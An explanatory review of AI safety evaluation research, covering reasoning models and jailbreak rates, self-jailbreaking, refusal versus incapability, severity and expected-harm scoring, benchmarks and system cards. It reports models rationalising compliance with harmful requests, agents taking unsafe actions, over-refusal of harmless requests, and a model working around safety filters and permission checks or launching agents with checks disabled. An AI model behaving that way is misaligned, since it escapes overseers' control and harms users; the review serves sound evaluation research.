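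The same study's remedy is better evidence that thinking overrides a decision the model could already make. The researchers recorded which requests a safe model, such as the reasoning model with thinking off, refused or complied with, and trained a small classifier to predict these decisions. They then trained the reasoning model so that its internal state, before it wrote any trace, matched the classifier's predictions. They also fine-tuned it to refuse harmful requests without thinking first. Together, these two steps cut the attack success rate of R1-7B on WildJailbreak from 64.4% to 18.8%, while the fine-tuning alone cut it only to 53.6%. The combined training also raised the model's refusals of ordinary harmless requests from 4.0% to 11.4%.

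The effect of thinking looks smaller and less consistent in models with a built-in switch for it. In Latif and colleagues' tests, turning on thinking raised the share of unsafe answers from Qwen3 models by 2 to 9 percentage points. In the A.X K2 tests, it made one model much easier to attack and another much harder. Developers trained these models to answer without a trace as a normal mode, whereas an R1 model with a forced empty trace is in an unusual situation. The very large safety gains in the R1 experiments may therefore exaggerate how much harm thinking does.

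### An audit of three training routes

*Does Reasoning Preserve Alignment?* (June 2026) compared open-weight reasoning models of 1.5 to 14 billion parameters with ordinary chat models of similar size, which it calls matched baselines. The reasoning models had been trained by supervised fine-tuning on written reasoning traces, reinforcement learning, or distillation from R1.

The audit covers six dimensions. For safety, it measures how often a model refuses harmful requests. For toxicity, the model continues offensive text, and an automated service scores the result. For stereotyping, the model agrees or disagrees with prejudiced statements. For ethics, it judges whether everyday actions are wrong. The privacy test checks whether the model repeats personal details from earlier in the conversation. For robustness, the model answers questions about news from before and after its training data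 ends. The scores cover only the final output, not the reasoning trace.

The headline comparison shows mathematics improving while everything else gets worse. Each row below is in per cent, and higher is better.

| Measure | Chat models | Reasoning models | Reasoning models included |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH500 (mathematics) | 49.8 | 70.8 | One small model from each route |
| Safety | 80 | 20 | Distilled |
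| Freedom from toxicity | 82.3 | 58.1 | Fine-tuned on traces |
| Freedom from stereotyping | 95.1 | 85.6 | Reinforcement learning |
| Ethics accuracy | 59.1 | 25.7 | Fine-tuned on traces |
| Privacy | 77.6 | 17.3 | Fine-tuned on traces |
| Answers to 2023 news questions | 6.3 | 0 | Fine-tuned on traces |

The problem with this comparison, as the last column shows, is that no single group of models gained 21 points in mathematics and lost on all six other measures. For example, the privacy row covers models fine-tuned on traces. These models leaked personal details in 82.72% of cases, even after seeing examples of how to refuse. Distilled models leaked them in 5.12% of cases, compared with 22.36% for the chat models.

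The mathematics row averages very different results. The small reinforcement-learning model scored 87.2% and the distilled one 82.8%, but the one fine-tuned on traces scored 42.4%, below the chat model. It also solved none of the AIME problems, while the chat model solved 6.7%. At this size, fine-tuning on traces, the method with the most severe losses elsewhere, did not improve the model's mathematics. Those losses look more like the effects of training that went badly than a consequence of better reasoning.

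The fall in safety from 80% to 20% is the most alarming figure and the hardest to check, because the audit gives only averages for it. It is also weak evidence that training reduced safety. The distilled models were trained from base models or models specialised in mathematics, so the chat models they are compared with are related models rather than earlier versions of them. The models fine-tuned on traces were trained from their baselines, but the safety row does not include them.

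The ethics result has a different problem, which is that the audit calculates accuracy only on the questions a model answered. As accuracy fell from 59.14% to 25.72%, refusals of these harmless questions rose from 0.52% to 82.73%, so the lower accuracy figure covers only a small share of the questions. It is also an average of only two models, because the third refused every question and had no accuracy to report. When its prompt included five worked examples, the third model refused none of the questions, so it had probably been failing to give a verdict in the required form rather than objecting to the questions.

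On the questions they answered, one of the fine-tuned models scored 19.49% and one of the chat models scored 26.39%, although guessing between the two possible answers would get about half right. Scores this far below chance suggest that the test sometimes parsed the answers incorrectly or that the models misunderstood the instructions. The audit shows that this training badly disturbed how the models respond to simple moral questions, but not that their moral judgement got worse by 33 points.

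The ranking of the training routes also changes when each reasoning model is compared with its own baseline. The audit instead compares each route with the average of all five chat models, which differ a lot, and on toxicity with a neutral prompt this makes fine-tuning on traces look worst. Measured against each model's own baseline, the average toxicity score rises by 22 points for reinforcement learning, 18 for fine-tuning on traces and less than one for distillation. In the stereotyping test, the reinforcement-learning average of 14.40% comes almost entirely from one small model, which gave a prejudiced response to 43.04% of neutral prompts, compared with 0% and 0.16% for the other two.

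### Measuring how far a model has drifted

The audit also measures how much each model's behaviour changed, using the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. Let Q(y | x) be the probability that the original model gives response y to prompt x, and P(y | x) the probability that the reasoning model does. Then:

D_KL(P ‖ Q) = E[log(P(y | x) / Q(y | x))], with y sampled from P

The researchers sample responses from the reasoning model, divide the probability of each response under that model by its probability under the original model, and average the logarithms of these ratios. The result is zero if the two models behave identically, and grows as the reasoning model writes more responses that the original would rarely write.

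KL divergence measures how much a model's behaviour has changed, but not whether the change was for the better. Suppose a model can only refuse or comply. If the original model refuses 90% of the time and the reasoning model 50%, the divergence is 0.51. If the original refuses 50% of the time and the reasoning model 90%, it is 0.37. The divergence is positive in both cases, although the reasoning model is less cautious than the original in the first and more cautious in the second.

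The audit reports these values for models with 1.5 billion parameters, using neutral prompts for ethics and toxicity:

| Comparison | News questions | Ethics | Toxicity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model to chat model | 13.35 | 8.59 | 23.38 |
| Chat model to reinforcement learning | 8.47 | 19.28 | 345.65 |
| Chat model to distilled model | 12.27 | 26.59 | 357.40 |
| Chat model to fine-tuning on traces | 294.32 | 409.57 | 474.24 |

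The model fine-tuned on traces drifted furthest on all three kinds of prompt and also had some of the worst results. This fits the idea that a large change in behaviour can weaken earlier safety training. But the analysis includes only three reasoning models, and the audit describes it as diagnostic rather than causal.

KL divergence can't separate the effects of thinking from the effects of training either. If z is the trace and y the answer, the total divergence splits into two parts:

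D_KL(trace and answer) = D_KL(trace) + E[D_KL(answer, given the trace)]

If a model reasons in a new way but still reaches the same answers from any given trace, the first part would be large and the second would be zero. Small differences also add up over the thousands of tokens in a trace, so a reasoning model can have a high total even if its answers have hardly changed. A developer would learn more from reporting the two parts separately.

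### Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards

Developers can also use KL divergence to limit drift during training. Cho, Song and colleagues, in *Breaking the Safety-Capability Tradeoff*, studied reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards in a form that maximises:

expected reward − β × D_KL(new model ‖ starting model)

The reward is 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise, and β sets how strongly training penalises drift. Cho and colleagues treat each response as following one of a limited number of paths. Path r has a probability of success g(r) and a probability of being safe s(r). They prove that the best possible model under this objective multiplies the starting probability of each path by a weight w(r) = exp(g(r)/β) and rescales the results so that they add up to 1. The change in safety is then:

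change in safe rate = Cov(s, w) / E[w]

If success and safety are independent, the covariance is zero and training leaves the safe rate unchanged. For example, suppose half of the starting model's paths always succeed, half always fail, and β is 1. Training raises the share of successful paths to 73%. If both kinds of path are safe 90% of the time, the safe rate stays at 90%. But if the successful paths are safe 80% of the time and the failing paths are always safe, the safe rate falls from 90% to about 85%.

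The proof treats each prompt separately. A harmful request earns no mathematics reward whatever the model does, so all paths from that prompt get the same weight and the theory predicts no change. In a real network, the same parameters handle mathematics and harmful requests, so training on one can alter the other, which is how safety training is thought to erode. The theory shows that the reward does not directly encourage unsafe behavior, but it does not rule out these side effects.

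Cho and colleagues compared six Qwen2.5 models trained by reinforcement learning, five on mathematics and one on programming, with the models they started from. They made the same comparison for OpenThinker-32B and s1.1-32B, which were trained on written reasoning traces. They tested the models on 1,418 harmful prompts from five sets, covering hate speech, controversial topics, physical danger and other subjects. One model rated the harm in each response from 0 to 4, and HarmBench's judge labelled the response as harmful or not.

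| Training method | Change in harm rating (0 to 4) | Change in share of harmful responses |
|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards | −0.019 | −3.2 points |
| Supervised fine-tuning on traces | +0.828 | +24.8 points |

The 95% confidence interval for the first change in harm rating is −0.040 to 0.006, so the change may be zero. The small fall in the share of harmful responses is statistically significant, as are both increases after fine-tuning. These models could learn to reason without becoming less safe.

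It is uncertain how far this finding extends. Three of the six reinforcement-learning models started from models without instruction tuning, which had little safety training to lose. Cho and colleagues trained the other mathematics models themselves on GSM8K, a set of school-level problems, and stopped early, which is much lighter training than the thousands of steps used for R1-Zero. OpenThinker and s1.1 learned to write very long traces, so the two groups differ in how much their behaviour changed as well as in how they were trained. A fairer test would be to train one chat model by each method until both versions reached the same score in mathematics, then compare their safety.

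Still, other evidence supports the same conclusion. Latif and colleagues found that a base model's share of unsafe answers barely changed when OLMo 3's developers applied reinforcement learning for mathematics, though a version trained on general tasks became much less safe. The toxicity results in the June 2026 audit seem to conflict with this, but the audit's reinforcement-learning group does not isolate the effect of that method. DeepScaleR, the small model that accounts for much of the stereotyping result, was distilled from R1 before its reinforcement learning began, so its faults may come from either stage.

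### Models that talk themselves into compliance

*Self-Jailbreaking* (Yong and Bach, International Conference on Learning Representations, 2026) combines the two explanations. It reports that reasoning models trained only on harmless mathematics or programming sometimes use their reasoning to justify answering harmful requests instead of refusing them. For example, when asked how to steal customers' card details, a model may assume that the user is a security professional testing a shop's defences, although the request doesn't mention this, and then help.

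Yong and Bach observed this in several open-weight models, including s1.1 and models distilled from R1. The models often still recognised that a request was harmful before they found an excuse to fulfil it. Reasoning training had made them more compliant in general, and the excuses in the trace then led them to judge the request as less harmful. On this account, training creates a weakness that thinking exposes, which would explain why turning off thinking restores much of the lost safety in some models and less in others.

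Excuses can't fully explain why the models comply, because in most of the HarmThoughts traces the model began the harmful task without making any excuse in the five sentences before. But the remedy that Yong and Bach tested supports their account. Including a small amount of safety reasoning in the training data was enough to keep the models refusing, which should not have been possible if thinking at length inevitably led to compliance.

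### Differences between kinds of attack

Any overall verdict on reasoning also depends on which attacks a study includes. *Weakest Link in the Chain* (Krishna, Rastogi and Galinkin, 2025) compared reasoning models with non-reasoning models across several kinds of attack. The reasoning models had a slightly lower average attack success rate (42.51% versus 45.53%), but differences were much larger on some attacks, in both directions. Reasoning models did up to 32 points worse against an attack in which another model keeps refining its prompts along several branches, but 29.8 points better against attempts to make them produce web code that carries an attacker's script.

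The average could easily have favoured the ordinary models if the mix of attacks had been different. The comparison also doesn't isolate the effect of thinking or of training, because it compares two groups of finished models. But it gives a reason to run the on/off experiments separately for each kind of attack. Thinking may help a model notice suspicious code and also give a persistent attacker more to exploit, and a single safe rate would average the two effects.

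## How to tell refusal from inability, and how to count severity

More reasoning can raise a model's attack success rate by making the model better at the harmful task, without making it more willing to do harm. *When Coding Agents Get Arms* (Sun and Zhang, 2026) gives a clear example. In the study, coding agents controlled a robot arm, mostly in simulation, on 36 tasks that a careful agent would have declined or questioned, such as wiping a power strip with a wet cloth. People then labelled each run as a refusal, a failed attempt or an unsafe outcome. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra reached an unsafe outcome in 72% of runs at low reasoning effort (26 of 36), 75% at medium and 94% at high (33 of 35). The sample is small, but the model never refused at any setting, so every harmless run was a failed attempt. A reported safe rate of 28% at low effort would have reflected only the model's failure to complete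 the tasks.

Ability also distorts a safe rate in the opposite direction. A strong model may give unsafe responses less often than a weak one, but the help in those responses may be far more useful. A safe rate counts all unsafe responses equally, however much damage each could do.

One way to avoid rewarding a model for failing at a harmful task is to count attempts as well as results. In one set of scenarios in *The Causal Impact of Tool Affordance on Safety Alignment in LLM Agents* (2026), Llama 3.1 attempted forbidden actions in 82% of cases and succeeded in 41%. These figures come from different test conditions, so the difference is only a rough guide to how many attempts failed. Another way is to pair each harmful task with a similar harmless one, as *SafeArena* (2025) does for agents that use websites. An agent that completes the harmless task but not the harmful one has presumably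 held back. But these agents sometimes failed for trivial reasons, such as a product appearing lower on the page, and two of them completed more of the harmful tasks than the harmless ones.

### Conditional safety in phone-use agents

Tang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Safe, or Simply Incapable?*, tested single decisions instead of whole tasks. They had people carry out tasks on Android phones, using more than 130 Chinese apps, and selected 700 moments at which the next action could be safe or unsafe. In one example, a user asks an agent to download a song and a payment page appears. The safe action is to ask the user before paying, and the unsafe action is to tap the subscription button. An agent that taps somewhere irrelevant also spends no money, but without showing any judgement.

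Each agent saw the user's instruction, the recent history and the screen, and proposed one action. A program classed the action as safe, unsafe or neither. Tang and colleagues call the share in the last group the capability-failure rate. Their harm measure is the share of unsafe actions, which leads to two very different ways of scoring safety:

Harmlessness = 1 − unsafe rate = safe rate + capability-failure rate

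Conditional safety = safe rate / (safe rate + unsafe rate)

An agent that does nothing useful still earns credit on harmlessness. Conditional safety excludes those cases and measures the share of relevant actions that were safe. The results below, in per cent, cover the 684 moments that the program could score. General ability is each agent's success rate on 7,168 ordinary steps.

| Agent | General ability | Safe | Unsafe | Capability failure | Conditional safety |
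|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 62.9 | 62.0 | 10.4 | 27.6 | 85.7 |
| Seed 2.0 Pro | 58.7 | 59.2 | 14.2 | 26.6 | 80.7 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 53.0 | 57.9 | 7.9 | 34.2 | 88.0 |
| MobileAgent 3.5 | 52.8 | 15.9 | 34.8 | 49.3 | 31.4 |
| Kimi 2.5 | 48.7 | 37.3 | 24.6 | 38.2 | 60.3 |
| MAI-UI 8B | 48.7 | 17.4 | 28.5 | 54.1 | 37.9 |
| GELab-Zero 4B | 47.9 | 10.5 | 41.5 | 48.0 | 20.2 |
| AutoGLM 9B | 26.7 | 19.0 | 9.5 | 71.5 | 66.7 |

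AutoGLM was harmless 90.5% of the time, second only to Claude, but it chose the safe action in only 19.0% of cases. Removing screenshots had a similar effect on stronger models. In a test of five models on about 200 moments, removing them improved harmlessness, with the average unsafe rate falling from 13.0% to 4.1%, but the average safe rate also fell, from about 52% to 19%.

Across the eight agents, general ability correlated at 0.906 with the share of cases free of capability failure. That share includes unsafe actions as well as safe ones, so the correlation shows only that more capable agents more often do something relevant. General ability correlated at 0.239 with conditional safety, and Tang and colleagues conclude that general ability does not reliably predict safe choices.

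The low correlation depends heavily on AutoGLM, which was by far the weakest agent but had fairly high conditional safety. Without it, the correlation for the other seven rises to about 0.71. A comparison of individual agents is better evidence for the conclusion. Claude Opus 4.6 and MobileAgent 3.5 had almost the same general ability, but their conditional safety was 88.0% and 31.4%. (Claude's general score used a more lenient rule for where a tap had to land, because its coordinates were consistently off.)

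One weakness of conditional safety is that each agent's figure covers only the moments that agent could handle. AutoGLM scored 100% on moments when it should have asked the user for confirmation, because it never acted unsafely in them, but only about 33% on harmful instructions. Its overall figure of 66.7% depends on how many moments of each kind it could handle, and another agent's figure reflects a different mix.

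Some capability failures do not reflect a true inability. Of the 2,390 failures in the main test, 98 were requests for the user's approval where the program expected a tap or another action on the screen. Counting these as safe changed the two correlations only slightly, to 0.873 and 0.192. Instructions can also change the same model's capability-failure rate. Gemini's rose from 30.0% to 46.5% when the team told the models that they could act without asking if the user had already given enough authority.

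### Planning ability and the intention to avoid danger

Zhang, Qu and colleagues (2026), in *Using large language models for embodied planning introduces systematic safety risks*, tried to measure caution even in plans that would not work. They wrote 12,279 robot tasks in a formal planning language, which specifies what must be true before each action and what changes after it. In one task, the robot has to put down a knife near a child. Leaving it on the table achieves the goal but triggers a danger, while shutting it in a drawer does not. The model is told that a child is near the table, but has to work out for itself that this makes the table dangerous. A program then checks the plan on three measures:

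- Feasibility (F) is the share of tasks on which the plan achieves the goal.
- Safety (S) is the share on which it achieves the goal without triggering a danger.
- Safety intention (SI) is the share on which it triggers no danger when the program lets every action go ahead, even one that would be impossible.

The main test used 1,044 tasks that a panel of seven models had found difficult, so its percentages do not show how often models plan dangerously in general. Among 18 open models with 3 billion to 671 billion parameters, feasibility ranged from 0.4% to 99.3%, but safety intention ranged only from 37.6% to 56.9%. For each tenfold increase in size, feasibility rose by an average of 26.8 percentage points and safety intention by 4.5. Safety intention therefore rose by about 0.17 points for each point of feasibility (4.5 / 26.8; 95% confidence interval 0.05 to 0.34).

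The researchers also found that multiplying the two parts gives a good estimate of the rate of safe plans:

S ≈ F × SI

For Llama 3.2 3B, the product is 0.005 × 0.414, or about 0.2%. For Llama 3.1 405B, it is 0.525 × 0.520, or about 27%. If the larger model had been no more cautious than the smaller one, the product would still have been about 22%. By this estimate, roughly four-fifths of the improvement came from better planning.

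The product explained 99% of the variation in safety across all 23 models in the study, including five proprietary ones. This close fit is not very surprising, because a safe plan must by definition both work and avoid danger. Multiplying the two rates therefore gives roughly the share of plans that are safe, as long as success at one is nearly independent of success at the other.

Measuring feasibility separately from safety intention shows that thinking mainly helped DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp produce workable plans. The model produced safe plans for 56% of tasks with thinking on, compared with 19% with thinking off. Feasibility rose by 48 points, to 99.3%, while safety intention rose by only 10, to 56.7%, so the increase in safe plans alone overstates the gain in safety. Two Qwen3 models produced fewer workable plans and fewer safe ones with thinking on.

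Three proprietary reasoning models scored much higher on safety intention: GPT-5 at high reasoning effort reached 81.4%, Gemini 2.5 Pro 73.7% and Gemini 3 Pro 71.6%. No open model exceeded 57%, with or without reasoning, so reasoning alone does not seem to explain the difference. Planning skill did not ensure safety either. Gemini 3 Pro failed to find a workable plan for only 0.4% of tasks, but its plans were dangerous for more than 28%.

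Safety intention may still give weak models too much credit. The program skips any action that does not exist in the task, so a garbled plan can avoid danger just by leaving out the dangerous step. If the smallest models benefited from this, caution improves with model size more than the ratio of 0.17 suggests. Human reviewers checked 50 plans and agreed with the program every time about whether the model had tried to avoid danger, which is reassuring, but the sample is small.

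The test also counts all dangers equally, so a robot that oversalts a dish fails just as badly as one that leaves a knife within a child's reach.

### StrongREJECT's graded score

A graded score can capture some of these differences. The judge that Souly and colleagues built for StrongREJECT decides whether a response is a refusal, then rates how specific and how convincing it is from 1 to 5. After rescaling both ratings to run from 0 to 1, it calculates:

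score = (1 − refused) × (specific + convincing) / 2

"Refused" is 1 for a refusal and 0 otherwise, so the overall score for a refusal is always 0. If the model complies and its response gets 4 for specificity and 3 for convincingness, the overall score is (0.75 + 0.5) / 2 = 0.625. A rambling answer with no usable content scores close to 0, even though the model did not refuse.

To check the judge, Souly and colleagues paid five people to rate 1,361 responses and took the median rating for each. The judge's scores were on average only 0.012 higher than these medians. Searching for refusal phrases, which treats any response without one as a complete success, gave scores 0.484 too high.

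Much of that excess came from jailbreaks that made models willing to answer but worse at answering. The team tried 37 jailbreaks on Dolphin, a model whose developers had removed its safety training, so the jailbreaks could change only how well it answered. Those that were best at getting other models to comply tended to make Dolphin's answers less useful. They also lowered GPT-4o's scores on ordinary knowledge questions. An attack can therefore have a high success rate and still give an attacker little useful help. None of these models was a reasoning model, and a model that is better at interpreting obscure prompts might lose less of its ability.

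StrongREJECT includes only requests that a person could answer from the internet, so even the maximum score does not mean that a model provided dangerous knowledge that is hard to find elsewhere. *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?* (2025) used the method on reasoning models but gave the judge only the final answer, so the score did not count any harmful information leaked in the reasoning trace.

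### How harmful R1's unsafe answers were

Zhou and colleagues suspected that reasoning models' unsafe answers would be more harmful than those of other models. They defined an unsafe answer's harmfulness as how much it helps with the malicious request. To measure this, they scored AIR-Bench answers with two reward models, which are trained to predict how people would rate an answer, and averaged two helpfulness ratings for each answer. R1's unsafe answers scored higher for helpfulness than DeepSeek-V3's with both reward models, as did R1-70B's compared with Llama 3.3's.

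Reward models are trained on ratings of ordinary answers, so they may give higher scores to detailed, well-organised responses even if those responses contain nothing useful to a criminal. Zhou and colleagues found that the reasoning models' answers were more detailed and better structured. Those qualities could make the answers more dangerous, but testing whether the instructions work would provide much stronger evidence.

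The comparison covers only requests to which both models in a pair gave unsafe answers. This stops a model from looking worse just because it answered more dangerous requests, but it leaves out every request that only one of the two handled safely. R1 was unsafe on 48.4% of AIR-Bench requests, so its comparison with V3 leaves out more than half of the benchmark. If R1 refused the most dangerous requests and V3 answered them, V3's worst answers would be missing. The result therefore shows which model was more helpful on requests where both were unsafe, but not which would do more harm overall.

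The simulated phishing conversations avoid this problem because both R1 and V3 attempted the deception in all 200. Llama 3.3 graded each attacker from 0 to 5 on persuasion, rapport and argument. R1 averaged 2.89 and V3 averaged 2.17. The gap was widest for persuasion (3.78 against 2.58) and small for rapport (1.86 against 1.70). R1-70B also scored higher than Llama 3.3 (1.96 against 1.61), even though Llama 3.3 was the grader. OpenAI's o3-mini averaged 0.15 because it rarely attempted the deception, so its score doesn't measure how persuasive it could be.

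Developers can reduce the severity of a model's failures even as its ability improves. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues, 2025) describes how OpenAI trained GPT-5 to give as much help as its safety rules allow, instead of choosing between full help and refusal. The reward multiplies a helpfulness score by a safety score that is lower for worse violations. On 620 prompts related to biological risks, 14.7% of GPT-5 Thinking's unsafe answers were moderately or highly harmful, compared with 42.7% for the older o3. These two models differ in many ways, but a pair of smaller models that differed only in safety training showed a similar shift towards milder failures.

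### Expected harm

Expected harm combines how often a model complies with how severe its unsafe answers are:

expected harm = share of requests answered × average severity of those answers

Suppose model A complies with 40% of harmful requests, with an average severity of 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 1. Model B complies with 20%, but its average severity is 0.8.

Model A: 0.40 × 0.3 = 0.12

Model B: 0.20 × 0.8 = 0.16

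If every answer counts as unsafe, model B has the better safe rate, at 80% against 60%, but its expected harm is higher. Expected harm is the share of requests answered multiplied by the average severity of those answers, which equals the average severity over all requests with refusals counted as zero. Using it to forecast harm requires assuming that an answer rated 0.8 is twice as bad as one rated 0.4, and that the test requests resemble what people with harmful aims would ask.

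In *FUSE*, Jin, Zhang and colleagues (2026) calculated expected harm for 12 commercial models using 200 questions about chemistry and biology, scoring severity from 0 to 100. GPT-3.5 Turbo answered every question, with an average severity of 69.6. DeepSeek-V4-Pro gave no answer to 10.5% of the questions, but its answers averaged 77.1. The two models' expected harm was almost the same, at 69.6 and 69.0.

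How researchers count empty replies can greatly change a model's expected harm. Claude Opus 4.8 refused in words only 1% of the time, but returned nothing for another 17% of questions, probably because a filter in the service blocked the reply. With those empty replies counted as safe, its expected harm was 63.9, the third-lowest of the 12 models. If the blocked replies were as severe as the ones that got through, the figure would be 77.2, the highest of the 12. The lower figure is the relevant one for people using that service, unless they find a way around the filter, in which case the higher one applies.

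In all three model families with several releases, the newest model's answers were more severe than the oldest model's. This could happen even if a family were becoming safer. Suppose a model gives 20 unsafe answers to 100 requests, ten with a severity of 0.2 and ten with 0.8. The average severity of its unsafe answers is 0.5, and its expected harm per request is 0.10. If the developer fixes only the ten mild failures, average severity rises to 0.8 while expected harm falls to 0.08. Severity is therefore hard to interpret without the compliance rate.

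### Who sets the severity scale

Model B's higher expected harm depends on rating model A's answers at 0.3 and model B's at 0.8. A modest disagreement about the milder answers could reverse the ranking. If another judge rated model A's answers at 0.5, A's expected harm would be 0.20, which is higher than B's. With B's rating unchanged, any rating above 0.4 for A's answers would make A look more dangerous.

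Disagreements of that size are common. Jin and colleagues asked three experts in chemical and biological safety to rate 50 responses that GPT-4o-mini had scored. The experts' averages were 46, 44 and 36 out of 100, while GPT-4o-mini's was 60. It ranked the responses in roughly the same order as the experts (a correlation of 0.63), so the researchers use its scores to compare models rather than to measure absolute risk.

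Severity scores depend on the rubric as well as the rater. Jin and colleagues give equal weight to how complete an answer is, how practical it is, how easy the materials are to get and how far the answer goes beyond public sources. Instructions copied from a public website could therefore score up to 75 out of 100, but someone who cares mainly about what a model adds to existing knowledge would rate them close to zero.

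OpenAI's four-level severity scale combines the worst harm that could follow with how likely it is. A reasoning model applies the scale without access to the company's content policy, but OpenAI still wrote the scale and ran the test. The company also asked outside reviewers, who didn't see the policy either, to rate responses to requests related to illegal activity. They rated half as many responses clearly unsafe for GPT-5 Thinking as for o3, so the improvement is less likely to be just a product of OpenAI's own grading.

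The likelihood of harm also depends on who receives the response. *Safe for Whom?* (2025) rates how severe a harm would be and how likely it is for a particular user, each from 1 to 7. Advice to take on a large debt may be reasonable for one person and ruinous for someone with no income, and a rater who sees only the response cannot tell which user will receive it.

Evaluators must also choose whether to judge a response on its own or against the request. In *From Prompt Risk to Response Risk*, Hu, Wei and Atluri (2026) compared human severity labels for requests and responses. They found that 61% of responses were less severe than the request, 36% equally severe and 3% more severe. Some of that 3% answered harmless requests, so a test made up only of harmful requests would miss them.

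For agents, a scale can rank actions by their consequences. *Beyond Attack-Success Rate* (2026) reports that a defence cut the attack success rate to zero, but one test episode (2%) still reached level 4 on a scale that runs to at least level 6. In that episode, the agent did the damage through a different channel. Publishing the share of episodes at each level, as this study does, lets readers who weigh the harms differently work out their own ranking.

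## Whether safety in the newest models keeps pace, and what tests can show

The loosest standard for "keeping pace" is that newer models fail less often than older ones. A stricter one is that the failure rate falls as fast as ability rises. A third is that expected harm, which depends on the severity of failures as well as their frequency, does not rise.

These standards can give conflicting results. In the invented example below, ability is the length of the longest task a model usually completes, and severity runs from 0 to 1.

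| Model | Unsafe responses | Longest task | Average severity | Expected harm per 1,000 requests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old model | 10% | 1 hour | 0.10 | 10 |
| New model A | 5% | 4 hours | 0.15 | 7.5 |
| New model B | 2% | 4 hours | 0.80 | 16 |
| New model C | 12% | 4 hours | 0.05 | 6 |

Model A fails half as often as the old model and does less expected harm, but its ability has quadrupled, so it misses the stricter standard. Model B fails a fifth as often as the old model, and its failure rate fell faster than its ability rose, but its expected harm is 60% higher because its failures are much worse. Model C fails more often than the old model but does less expected harm.

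The stricter standard also depends on how one measures ability. If the new models had instead raised a mathematics score from 60% to 80%, ability would have grown by only a third, and model A would pass. Expected harm per request also ignores how much people use a model. If model A received three times as many requests as the old model, it would cause more than twice as much total harm.

Anthropic faced this conflict with Claude Mythos Preview, a model from earlier in 2026. According to *Section 4a*, part of a third-party summary of the model's system card (the safety report that accompanies a release), Anthropic called it the best-aligned model it had released and the one that probably posed the greatest alignment-related risk. The model acted on bad aims less often than earlier models but could do more damage when it did.

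### Refusal tests near 100%

According to *Section 8* of the same summary, Mythos Preview responded safely to Anthropic's standard harmful requests 97.84% of the time, compared with 99.27% for the older Claude Opus 4.6. The scores are close, but the newer model failed about three times as often (2.16% against 0.73%). It also refused fewer harmless requests (0.06% against 0.71%). Even a perfect successor to Opus 4.6 could have gained only 0.73 points on the first measure.

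Chance greatly affects test results when unsafe responses are this rare. Suppose a model gives unsafe responses to 0.5% of requests and its successor to 0.25%. On a test of 1,000 requests, they would average 5 and 2.5 failures, but the successor would have at least as many failures as the older model in about 23% of such comparisons.

Judge error also distorts the results more when unsafe rates are low. With a judge that has 80% sensitivity and 99% specificity, a fall in the true unsafe rate from 1% to 0.5% would appear as a fall from 1.8% to 1.4%.

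Developers respond by writing harder tests or stricter graders, but the new scores can't be compared with earlier ones. Mythos Preview gave appropriate responses in 94% of longer conversations about suicide and self-harm, compared with 64% for Opus 4.6. *Section 8* attributes the improvement to updated graders, which check for things like referral to crisis services. Neither figure is comparable with scores from the older graders.

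Tests of dangerous ability can saturate too. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, published in September, describes a test of how well the model could run an online influence campaign. A version of the model without safety training scored in the range that Anthropic associates with one of its thresholds for harmful manipulation. Anthropic called the result inconclusive, partly because the test seemed saturated and its targets were simulated people.

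Measuring the effort needed to get around a model's safeguards avoids the ceiling, because effort has no upper limit. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests models before release, records how long its testers need to find a universal jailbreak, a general way around a model's safety rules. That time rose from minutes to several hours between two generations of models, roughly a 40-fold increase, according to the UK government's announcement *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*. The testers still found a way past every system. The time also depends on the testers' skill and covers a service's filters as well as the model, so the increase shows better protection but doesn't show that the models themselves have become less likely to comply with harmful requests.

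### ForesightSafety Bench

A broad test can include areas where models still fail often. A group led by the Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance released *ForesightSafety Bench* in February 2026. It covers 94 kinds of risk in three tiers. The first covers basic safety, including privacy, illegal use and whether an agent accepts interruption. The second covers robots, scientific research, social manipulation, the environment and catastrophic risks, and the third covers eight industries, including healthcare and finance. The researchers tested 22 models, with and without five kinds of jailbreak, and ranked 18 of them for overall safety.

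Claude models ranked safest, with DeepSeek and GPT models level with them or just behind. Gemini and Llama models were less consistent under attack. Llama models looked robust when asked directly, but jailbreaks raised their attack success rates, in some cases several times over and in others by orders of magnitude. For some Claude models, jailbreaks lowered the rate, perhaps because the disguise made a request look suspicious. Nearly all the models did well on basic and industrial safety and much worse on agents, science, robots and catastrophic risks. The researchers suggest that developers have had longer to train against the older, better-known risks.

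The researchers also claim that their results support a trade-off between performance and safety. Their evidence is that the Speciale variant of DeepSeek-V3.2 was far easier to jailbreak than the standard model. They write that pursuing extreme reasoning efficiency "often inevitably" encroaches on safety. One pair of models cannot support such a general claim, and this pair is a poor test of it. DeepSeek trained Speciale only on reasoning data, while the standard model's reinforcement learning also covered human preferences. Speciale may therefore be less safe because it missed that training rather than because it reasons better.

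In the same study, however, attack success rates on basic safety fell markedly from Gemini 2.5 Flash to Gemini 3 Flash Preview, a newer and more capable model from the same developer. The researchers attribute changes between versions largely to safety training and specialised fine-tuning. If they are right, a trade-off between capability and safety is not inevitable, but may appear when a developer specialises a model without repeating its safety training.

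The ranking cannot show whether safety is keeping pace, because it only compares models with each other. If every model became twice as safe, the order would stay the same.

### What developers and evaluators published in late 2026

Anthropic's results for successive Claude models come closest to showing a trend. Claude Mythos is the same model as Claude Fable but has more permissive safeguards. The September system card reports mixed results for Mythos 5.1. The model rarely refused harmless requests on sensitive subjects, but it gave undesirable responses to single harmful requests somewhat more often than recent Claude models. It resisted planted instructions better than any earlier Claude model on an outside test, but it accepted users' unverifiable claims to be authorised more readily than Claude Opus 5.

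Anthropic also monitors how Mythos 5.1 behaves in the company's own work. In fewer than 0.01% of monitored responses, the model worked around a safety filter or a broken permission check, or launched other agents with such checks turned off. It did so to finish the user's task, apparently without any aim of its own. This is more direct evidence than a test score, but it covers only what the monitoring caught, and a rate below 0.01% could still mean almost 100 cases per million responses.

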